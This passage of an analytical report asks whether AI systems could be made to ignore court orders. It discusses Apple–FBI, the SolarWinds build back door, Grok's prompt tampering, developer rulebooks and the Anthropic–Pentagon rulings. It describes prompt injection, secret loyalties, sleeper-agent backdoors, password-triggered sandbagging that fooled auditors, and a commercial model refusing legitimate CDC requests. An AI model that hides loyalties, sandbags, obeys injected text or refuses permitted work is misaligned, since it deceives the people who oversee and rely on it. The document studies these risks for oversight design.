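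Suppose the court in the face-matching example gets its certificate from a foreign company because no local office is good enough. The judge who ruled against the cameras then convicts a businessman with powerful friends abroad, and a foreign government puts her on its sanctions list. The company has to stop serving her. It may revoke her certificate or decline to renew it, which for a 47-day certificate makes a difference of only a few weeks. The ministry played no part in this, and no court in the country can order the company to resume service. Governments worry about depending on their own suppliers in the same way, and the Pentagon has voiced this fear about an AI developer's veto.

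The obvious remedy is a domestic issuer, but that issuer would normally belong to the executive, so the court would depend on the executive instead of a foreign issuer. Russian bank customers made a similar trade when they installed the state root. Two issuers, one domestic and one foreign, would serve the court better if the ministry's system accepted a stop order certified by either. Blocking the court's orders would then require both issuers to act, although a forger would need to compromise only one. That is probably a worthwhile tradeoff for an order that only switches cameras off.

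## Incident and court records on software updates

A court with certificates from two issuers would be hard to cut off, but the company that supplies the face-matching software could still make the court's orders useless without anyone stealing its key or revoking its certificates. The company sends updates to the ministry's system, and an update can change which orders the system accepts as valid.

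### How a signed update works

The vendor installs its public key in the device before delivery and signs each update with the matching private key. The device installs only updates with a valid vendor signature. Once an update is running, the device checks court orders using whatever rules the update contains.

An update to the ministry's system could replace the trust anchors or the verifier. It could also leave both unchanged and alter what the system does after verification, so that it accepts and records the stop order but keeps matching faces.

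An inspector who later examined the court's certificates would find them all in order.

### What the FBI wanted from Apple

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone. Agents had a warrant to search it and the consent of the county, which owned it, but not the passcode. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

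Neither the FBI nor Apple had the phone's passcode, so the FBI wanted Apple to remove the obstacles to guessing it. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym agreed on 16 February 2016. *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*, from the US District Court for the Central District of California, required Apple to disable the automatic erasure, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, and ensure the software added no delay between attempts. The order suggested a signed file that would load into the phone's temporary memory, leave its operating system and data unchanged, and run only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises and give the FBI remote access. It could also propose another method, and it had five business days to object.

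The passcode check on an iPhone does much the same job as the verifier in the ministry's system. The FBI planned to leave the passcode and the encryption unchanged and replace the rules around them, but it needed Apple's signature to do so. The US Department of Justice (2016) told the court in its application that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help.

### The legal argument

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from a suspect's line. Under that ruling, a court considers how far removed the company is from the matter, how heavy the burden would be, and whether its help is necessary.

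The US Department of Justice argued in its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) that all three factors favoured the order. It said Apple was close to the matter because iPhones run only software that Apple has signed and Apple keeps sending them signed updates long after the sale. The department called this control "suzerainty", the authority of a feudal lord. It said the burden was light because Apple had estimated that six to ten of its 100,000 employees would need two to four weeks. It argued that Apple's help was necessary because the FBI could not run its own software on the phone without Apple's signature. The department also cited a 1980 appeal ruling that had required a telephone company to program its computers to trace calls.

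Apple (2016) answered that the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, and that Congress had debated giving the government this power and declined. The telephone companies had used tracing tools they already owned, and in one case the programming took less than a minute. Apple, however, would have to write and test a new operating system, which it called "GovtOS" and considered too dangerous to create.

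Apple and the Justice Department also argued over whether the software would endanger other phones. Apple's signature on an operating system includes a number unique to the phone. The department pointed out that if a thief stole the file and changed the number, the signature would no longer match and no intact iPhone would run it. Apple's engineer Erik Neuenschwander replied that once GovtOS existed, Apple could prepare it for another phone of the same model in minutes. Both were probably right, because the number protects against someone who steals the file but not against someone who can make Apple sign it again. The FBI's director had told Congress that he would "of course" go back to the courts in future cases.

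In a footnote, the department mentioned that Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key, which would take less of Apple's labour. It cited an appeal court's decision to uphold penalties against a company that had failed to obey an order to produce a private key and otherwise help monitor encrypted email. Apple took the footnote as a threat. Elsewhere in the brief, the department called the code and the key "the keys to the kingdom" and stressed that it had not requested them. With both, and engineers who understood the code, the department could have changed the software on any iPhone it seized without asking Apple, and it would have had no technical need for a judge's approval.

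The case ended without a ruling on the principle. On 28 March the government reported that it had got into the phone without Apple's help. The next day Pym withdrew her order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot (US District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). A magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request in February, but his decision did not bind other courts.

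Apple publicly held out for six weeks, with some of the best-known lawyers in the country. A small supplier might well sign at once. For years, Apple had extracted data from locked iPhones under court orders without objecting, until it redesigned the phones so it no longer could. In 2016 it complained that judges had issued those earlier orders without hearing the other side. Such orders attract little notice when the company complies.

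The ministry with the cameras would be trying to escape a court order, so it would be unlikely to ask a judge for help. It could instead pressure its supplier through the contract or a national security law.

### SolarWinds

Network administrators use Orion, a program from the Texas company SolarWinds, to monitor their organisations' computers. In 2020, spies used it to get into some of those organisations. They changed the program before SolarWinds signed it, so they did not need the company's signing key.

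Programmers write source code, and a build server turns it into the finished program. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms that investigated the break-in, describes a tool the intruders placed in the build system. When the server started building Orion, the tool swapped one source file for a version containing a back door. After the build, it restored the original file, and anyone who reviewed the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. The tool also had safeguards to keep the build from failing, since a failure might have made the developers look more closely.

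Intruders probably broke into SolarWinds in September 2019, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In October, SolarWinds unknowingly sent its customers an update containing the intruders' test code. By February 2020 the real back door was in place, and SolarWinds signed the infected versions and distributed them as normal updates, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The signature did not help identify infected copies afterwards, because SolarWinds had signed clean and infected files alike. Under a post about the attack by Johannes Ullrich of the SANS training institute, a customer reported that his copy carried the listed signer's fingerprint but showed none of the other signs of infection.

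SolarWinds' *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors dated 14 December, puts the infected releases between March and June. The company had more than 300,000 customers and had warned roughly 33,000 Orion users on 13 December. It believed fewer than 18,000 had installed an infected version.

The intruders used the back door against only a few of the SolarWinds customers who had installed it. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said the intruders were likely of Russian origin and had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021)). SolarWinds later estimated that fewer than 100 of its customers had been hacked this way (The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*). SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but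 the two counts are close. By either count, more than 99% of those who installed the back door apparently saw no further attack, which must have helped keep it secret.

The attackers wanted to read their victims' files, and there is no sign that they changed any rules about whose orders a machine obeys, but the same method would work for that too. If someone broke into the ministry's supplier in a similar way, auditors could approve the verifier's source code while the cameras ran a different verifier with a genuine signature. The attacker could also send the altered version to every customer and activate it in only one country.

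### The change to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's operator can change its behavior without changing the model by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The edited prompt included an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began repeatedly bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa.

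xAI announced the next day that it had investigated and reversed an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies. The company had a review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", according to the statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI did not explain how. It did not disclose who was responsible either, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted.

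xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to have staff watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. The new checks on employees suggest that an employee had made the change, but xAI's statement is the only evidence for that. The company had already blamed an unauthorised edit for an episode in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

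Publishing the prompts was an incomplete remedy. In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. xAI traced this to an update that had been active for 16 hours, in code that fed the bot and was separate from the language model, as NDTV's *We deeply apologise* reported. The update included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, looked for that line in the published history of Grok's prompts and did not find it. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. By xAI's account, the July failure was a mistake in its own update, so nobody had evaded a review, but outsiders who relied on the published prompts would have missed the instructions that caused it. Public logs of released software are one attempt to address this problem.

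The May incident was small. It lasted about a day and produced offensive posts, and Grok was not checking anyone's signature. But it is a documented case in which one insider apparently changed the behaviour of an AI system in public use without a new model or a stolen key. Either the insider or the method was clumsy. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Grok applied its new instruction so often that users noticed immediately. But if someone told the ministry's system to treat court orders as advice until an official confirmed them, nobody would notice until a court sent an order.

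### Compulsion, intrusion and insiders

| | Apple, 2016 | SolarWinds, 2020 | Grok, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the change | FBI, through a court | Outside intruders, probably Russian | Apparently an employee |
| What the vendor did | Refused to sign | Signed without knowing | Reversed the change |
| Time until the public knew | None; the order was public | About nine months after the first infected release | About a day |

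A signature check on updates would not have stopped any of these cases. Apple's signature on GovtOS would have been genuine, as SolarWinds' signatures were, and the person who edited Grok's prompt was working inside xAI's own systems.

A vendor wants to undo the work of intruders and rogue employees, and can do so once it finds out. SolarWinds sent its customers a repair within days of the warning. A vendor acting under a valid legal order can't do that, even if it objects. Legal compulsion is harder to reverse than the other two dangers, though it is easier to contest beforehand. It is probably the greatest of the three for a court trying to restrain a ministry, because the ministry belongs to the branch of government most likely to have the power to compel the vendor.

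### Whether to allow updates at all

None of these methods would work on the ministry's system if nobody could update it. Customers who installed Orion before March 2020 and skipped the next few releases never received the back door.

They also missed every repair in those releases. Neuenschwander described iPhone security as a never-ending battle in which attackers look for a new weakness each time Apple closes one. Programs whose owners did not install the eMudhra fixes kept trusting keys that anyone could compute. Even the victims of the SolarWinds update had to remove the back door by installing another SolarWinds update. Fixing a system's flaws requires that someone be able to update it, and whoever can do so keeps control of the system.

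The supplier could freeze only the verifier, which is a small program, and keep updating everything else. But small programs can have serious flaws too. Microsoft's mail servers accepted a consumer key for government mailboxes because a check was missing, and a mistake like that in a frozen verifier would be permanent. Updates to the rest of the system, or a new version of the AI model, could also make the system disregard an order that the verifier had accepted. Control over new versions of Anthropic's Claude models is already in dispute.

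Systems could also wait before accepting an update, as internet resolvers wait 30 days before they trust a new root key. A month's wait would probably have exposed the edit to Grok's prompt, if outsiders could have read it. It would not have exposed the SolarWinds back door, which went unnoticed for nine months, and it would give attackers a month to exploit any flaw the update was meant to fix.

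For most systems, updates are worth the risk, because new flaws are nearly certain and a hostile vendor is less likely. The ministry's cameras are different because the system has to obey a court even when its owner objects. Every update to it, including a change of prompt or settings, should need a second signature from someone who answers to the courts. Neither a supplier under pressure from the ministry nor a single employee could then change the rules alone. The second signer would have to build the program independently and compare the results, since reading the source code would not have revealed the back door in Orion. The courts would also need a deputy who could sign at short notice, because an urgent repair might otherwise be delayed while the second signer is away.

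## AI developers as the root of trust: their published rules and the court record

A second signature on every update would stop the supplier from secretly changing the ministry's system, but it would not help if the system had never treated the courts as an authority. Suppose a language model runs the face-matching system, plans its searches and handles incoming orders. The verifier can confirm that a stop order is genuine, but the model still has to act on the order. Its training determines whether it puts the court above the ministry. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published the rules they want their models to follow.

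### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI first published its *Model Spec* in 2024 and has revised it several times. The December 2025 version ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and only OpenAI can write them. System rules rank second, and OpenAI can also change these through system messages. Instructions from the developer, OpenAI's term for a business that builds a product on the model, rank third, and the user's rank fourth. Guidelines, defaults that a business or user may change, rank last.

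OpenAI trains the model on root rules rather than sending them as messages, so nothing in a conversation should override them. For other instructions, OpenAI's format labels each part of a conversation as coming from the system, the business, the user or a connected tool, and the label determines the text's authority. If a user types that a message comes from OpenAI, the message still has only the user's authority. Web pages, quoted documents and tool output have no authority by default.

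In the ministry's system, the verifier's report that a court has ordered a stop would probably reach the model as tool output. The ministry, as the business customer, could instruct the model to treat such reports as binding, but it could also delete that instruction. Only a rule at the root or system level could put the court above the ministry, and OpenAI controls both levels. The court's certificate may be valid under the national root, but it has no authority over the model unless OpenAI's rules allow it.

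### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. It names three kinds of "principals" whose instructions Claude should take into account: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the ranking is not strict, and Claude should refuse even Anthropic if it asks for something seriously unethical. When principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic bases that authority on its legal and social responsibility for Claude and does not claim special wisdom.

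Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, which rarely intervenes in conversations. Anthropic hopes to establish trusted communication with its models in both directions, but the constitution contains no signature check that Claude could use to verify that a message is from Anthropic. Anthropic exercises its authority over Claude mainly through training, so in practice whoever controls the training holds that authority.

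The constitution also says that Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that its weights have been stolen or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes themselves involve extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining and shutdown, because Anthropic does not want a model to behave dangerously on a mistaken suspicion. This is a reasonable choice, but it means that a thief who can retrain the model only has to overcome its refusal to help. OpenAI's spec is less detailed. It ties the model's goals to the version of the spec on which OpenAI trained it, partly to protect against unauthorised changes.

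Under another rule, Claude must never help anyone, including Anthropic, seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of power. But Anthropic wrote the rule and can revise it. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025 and adopted some changes to its published rules, and Anthropic has asked outside experts and its own models for comments, but neither company gives outsiders a vote. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, and a ministry is the kind of customer that might buy one.

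Designers can reduce this dependence by letting a plain program carry out the order. If the program that verifies the order also cuts the camera feed, the order takes effect even if the model would not have obeyed the court. That works for stopping a system, but an order to delete one person's records while the search for a missing child continues would probably depend on the model to carry it out.

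### Singular and secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that control over AI could let a few people seize a state. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some could refuse. If AI systems did their work and obeyed one person, that person would need far fewer willing helpers.

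An AI system that openly obeys one leader has what the Forethought report calls a singular loyalty. A president could demand this of military systems, and a signature check would not stop it, because the president's signature would be genuine and the systems would accept only that signature.

A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else, such as a foreign spy service or an executive of the company that trained it. The loyalty is like a hidden key in a verifier, but it is harder to find because inspectors can't yet read a large model's weights, as they can a verifier's code, well enough to rule out a hidden purpose. An AI system that helps build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them.

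Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules under which AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Auditors would test models for secret loyalties, and developers would tighten security against their own staff as well as outside hackers. Several independent groups would have access to the most powerful systems, so that no leader had sole access.

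No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument assumes that AI systems will be able to replace many of the people a usurper needs. Experiments suggest that a secret loyalty is technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave harmfully only after a trigger, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This does not show that anybody has built a secret loyalty into a product. The proposed audits would be worth having anyway, because a government that buys a model needs more assurance than its maker's word.

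### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US military has brought a developer's control over its model before judges. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of them uncontested. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

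In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

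At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said he could use to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

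Hegseth signed the formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying them, sent Amodei new contract language and told him "we are very close here".

The threat to use the Defense Production Act bears most directly on control of the root of trust, because forcing the supplier to comply might have given the government the model on its own terms. Hegseth instead chose to exclude the supplier, which meant giving up its model.

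### Whether Anthropic could change a delivered model

Michael's four-page memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain back doors. Anthropic answered with evidence that the government did not rebut:

- Anthropic delivers the model to the department or its main contractor, and afterwards cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
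- It cannot see what the department asks Claude. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov records risk scores, but Anthropic can't read them and the tool cannot intervene.
- A delivered model does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.
- Cloud companies and the department test each new model before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests.

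This evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, who had an interest in the result. But the department had the models on its systems and was well placed to contradict the staff's account. By the time of the California ruling, the government had backed away from the claim about back doors, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

Two incidents gave the government some basis for its worry. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and the court saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. Later an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had submitted press reports to the court that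 identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The California court found no record of any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to it.

Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that at a December 2025 meeting its leaders had said the department would have to call them for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. This requirement was a contract term under negotiation, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it, though a commander might well find such a call intolerable.

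The government's remaining, narrower fear was that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously" train its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivery. Forethought would call this a secret loyalty. The California court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that the record contained no explanation of why the department's own tests would miss such a change. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that tests could miss it, but the same worry applies to every developer, including those the department preferred.

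### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. The two laws involved are similar but define a supply chain risk differently. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

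| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

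Judge Rita Lin in California stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked. She ruled against the department because the measures went far beyond choosing a supplier, and because Hegseth had tied them to Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". She also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage from a company they were still negotiating with. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers.

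In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority viewed training Claude to refuse certain tasks as a way of manipulating the product. It read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

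For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority did not need to find that Anthropic could reach into a delivered model, a claim the government had abandoned. "Push" may mislead, because on the California evidence Anthropic can only offer a whole new model, which the department tests before use. But the underlying point is sound, because a customer who wants better models every few months depends on the developer for what goes into each one. Testing may reveal that a new version refuses certain orders, but it can't make the developer supply one that obeys.

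The two courts also emphasised different restrictions. Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", which is true of its training in general. Lin found that the usage policy for military work, including the two disputed prohibitions, was purely contractual, and both can be correct. A refusal built into the model works even if nobody at Anthropic knows about the request, but a contract term works only if the customer obeys it or a court enforces it. The California ruling does not establish that Claude Gov would have refused either prohibited use.

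The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the other statute, but the two courts disagree about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit noted that the department had tolerated years of advocacy by Anthropic without retaliating, and had kept seeking a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history, because two years of good relations under the same restrictions suggested that the restrictions alone had not caused the break.

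Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct because it came after words about sabotage and malice. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. The law-firm article in National Law Review goes further and suggests that the ruling could reach a company that cuts off customers for not paying, or one that can send software updates, though the court did not decide such a case.

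On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably grant a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Meanwhile, the department can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

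### A private veto or a supplier's terms

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The serious argument behind the rhetoric is that voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's board, and that an officer who relies on a model needs to know it will carry out a lawful order. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) criticised the California decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit's majority ended on a similar point. It said that an overly constrained model that shuts down during an operation and an unconstrained one that picks the wrong target are both national security concerns, and concluded that the president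 and the secretary must balance the two risks.

The other reading starts from ordinary commerce. A commentator in Lawfare thought the case should be simple, since a company may decide which uses it sells its product for, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy something else but cannot set out to destroy the company. On this view, Anthropic's refusal is also a check on the executive. "All lawful uses" covers whatever the law has not yet forbidden, and the executive's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful. A supplier that refuses to help with mass surveillance makes it harder to carry out, much as a reluctant official would.

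Neither court found that either side's worst fear had come true. Nobody showed that Anthropic had disabled a model in use or hidden a purpose in one, or that the department had planned to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to let it kill without human control. The D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth's fear was reasonable enough to satisfy a statute that gives him wide discretion, but it did not find that the danger was real.

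On this evidence, Anthropic had less than a veto over delivered models. It could refuse to sell on certain terms, but the department could replace it, so Anthropic was also a weak check on the executive. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the department could escape the restrictions by switching. A developer has much more power when its model is far better than the alternatives, or when a customer has built so much around the model that leaving would take years. Even then, the public would be relying on a company policy that the owners can change.

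Suppose a supplier trained the ministry's model to stop matching faces whenever a court ordered it to. Under a law like the one in the D.C. case, the ministry could argue that the supplier had manipulated the product to deny it a function. Its argument would be weaker than Hegseth's, because a use that a court has forbidden is no longer lawful. But even if it lost, the ministry could buy its next model from a supplier that hadn't trained its model to obey court orders. The legislature could prevent this by requiring every model in the system to obey the courts and by having someone outside the ministry test each new version.

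## Experiments on whether AI models respect the source of an order

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rankings of whose instructions their models should follow, but publishing a ranking doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Researchers have tested how reliably models prioritize instructions by source, and whether outsiders can tell when someone has secretly trained a model to serve somebody else.

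### Training a ranking into the model

In April 2024 Eric Wallace and five colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains models to prioritize some sources over others. Until then, models often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than text from untrusted users and third parties, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'instruction hierarchy' could make AI models harder to fool*. An attacker could therefore hide an instruction in a web page for a model to read, an attack called prompt injection. The original hierarchy ranked the system message first, the user second and the output of outside tools last. OpenAI later added a rank for developers just below the system message.

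The method teaches a model to judge whether an instruction from a low-ranking source conflicts with those above it, rather than to ignore every such instruction. Many are harmless, as Willison (2024) noted, and refusing them all could make a product worse. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) write this as a procedure in *IH-Challenge*. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set that the source at rank i would accept. Working down from the top rank, the model keeps Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, the responses that are still allowed and also satisfy this source. If there are none, it ignores this source and keeps Bᵢ₋₁.

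In the face-matching example, the model cannot obey both the ministry's instruction to match every face and the court's order to stop. The court's order arrives as tool output, which has the lowest rank, so a model that applied the rule perfectly would ignore it unless a higher-ranked message had told it to obey the courts.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow the ranking by setting another model against it. The attacking model writes a low-ranking message to make the other break a high-ranking rule, such as never revealing a PIN. A short program checks the answer and rewards the defending model if it kept the rule. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, including a rise from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks as they went. But on conflicts between the system message and the developer, the score stayed at 86%. This conflict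 matters most to the court, because a rule in the system message would have to override the ministry's instructions.

### How well models rank their instructions

The broadest recent test is *IH-Benchmark* (2026), by McCauley, Kan and Martin of HiddenLayer, an AI security company with an interest in finding weaknesses. They ran 2,688 scenarios five times each on 32 model configurations. In some scenarios, the user asks the model to break a rule in the system message. In others, text returned by a tool, such as an email or a product description, contains an instruction the user never gave. IHEval, a 2025 test, used prewritten tool messages, whereas some of the newer scenarios let the model choose its own tools and continue from the results.

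On average, models followed the system message in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, and the user's wishes in 69.6% of conflicts with tool text. GPT 5.4 did much better, scoring 98.3% and 97.2%, each nearly eight points above GPT 5.2. Qwen 3 235B, the weakest, resisted instructions in tool text only 5.4% of the time, but it dates from 2025 and newer models do better. Developers have released newer models since the test, so the top scores are probably out of date too.

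A stop order resembles a ban on using any tool. Models obeyed such a ban in only 53.2% of tests when the user pushed against it, but they obeyed a ban on one particular tool in 89.5%. GPT 5.4 obeyed every such ban.

A model scores well on tool text by ignoring instructions that arrive through a tool, as a court's order probably would. A high score could therefore mean that the model would ignore the court. Grok 4.20 ignored such instructions in 31.0% of cases when the system message contained no warning about tool text, and in 88.9% when it contained a detailed one. A ministry that wanted its model to ignore the courts could add the same warning and describe it as good security practice.

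A real government also has more ranks than these tests do. For example, a supreme court outranks a district court, and a minister outranks a contractor. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks, marked by numbers in the prompt. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of them. Four other models were tested on both these tasks and McCauley and colleagues' test.

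| Model | System message over user | User over tool text | Up to 12 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 32.7% |

The last column looks worse partly because a model failed the whole task if it missed a single instruction, but the ranks also made the task harder. When Zhang and colleagues added ranks and conflicts while keeping the number of instructions to obey constant, accuracy fell by between 6.8 and 24.1 points, depending on the model. Changing the rank numbers slightly, without changing their order, reversed the result on at least 8% of coding tasks for five of the six models they tried, a mistake that an ordinary program comparing two numbers would not make.

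Using a second model as a supervisor may not help. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers. When the system message and the user disagreed, the judges tended to prefer the answer that obeyed the user. On a set of examples with many such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing.

Someone with access to a running model may also be able to tamper with how it settles conflicting instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that some of its eight models favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and on others the label made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but the researchers could tell from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By altering that activity, they raised its obedience to the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. They tested this on only one small model and four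 conflicts. If it works more widely, whoever runs the ministry's servers could change the model's choice without retraining it or editing its instructions.

In all these tests, a label or an instruction's position in the text indicated its source. None gave a model an order with a genuine cryptographic signature, and many of the rules concerned wording or format. The tests are therefore indirect evidence of how a government's system would treat a court.

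### Looking for a hidden loyalty

A model could rank its instructions correctly in every test and still have a hidden exception, such as ignoring court orders about one minister's programme. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams with different levels of access audit a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three teams found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that questioning the model directly did not reveal it, but tools that read the model's internal activity could.

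A later audit went much worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. After 160 working hours to question the models and examine their internal activity, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the altered models and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. The opposing team had given the honest models harmless quirks, such as using double negatives.

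The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored both altered models to full performance, but it sometimes also improved the honest ones, so it removed the problem more reliably than it detected it. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a general failure rate.

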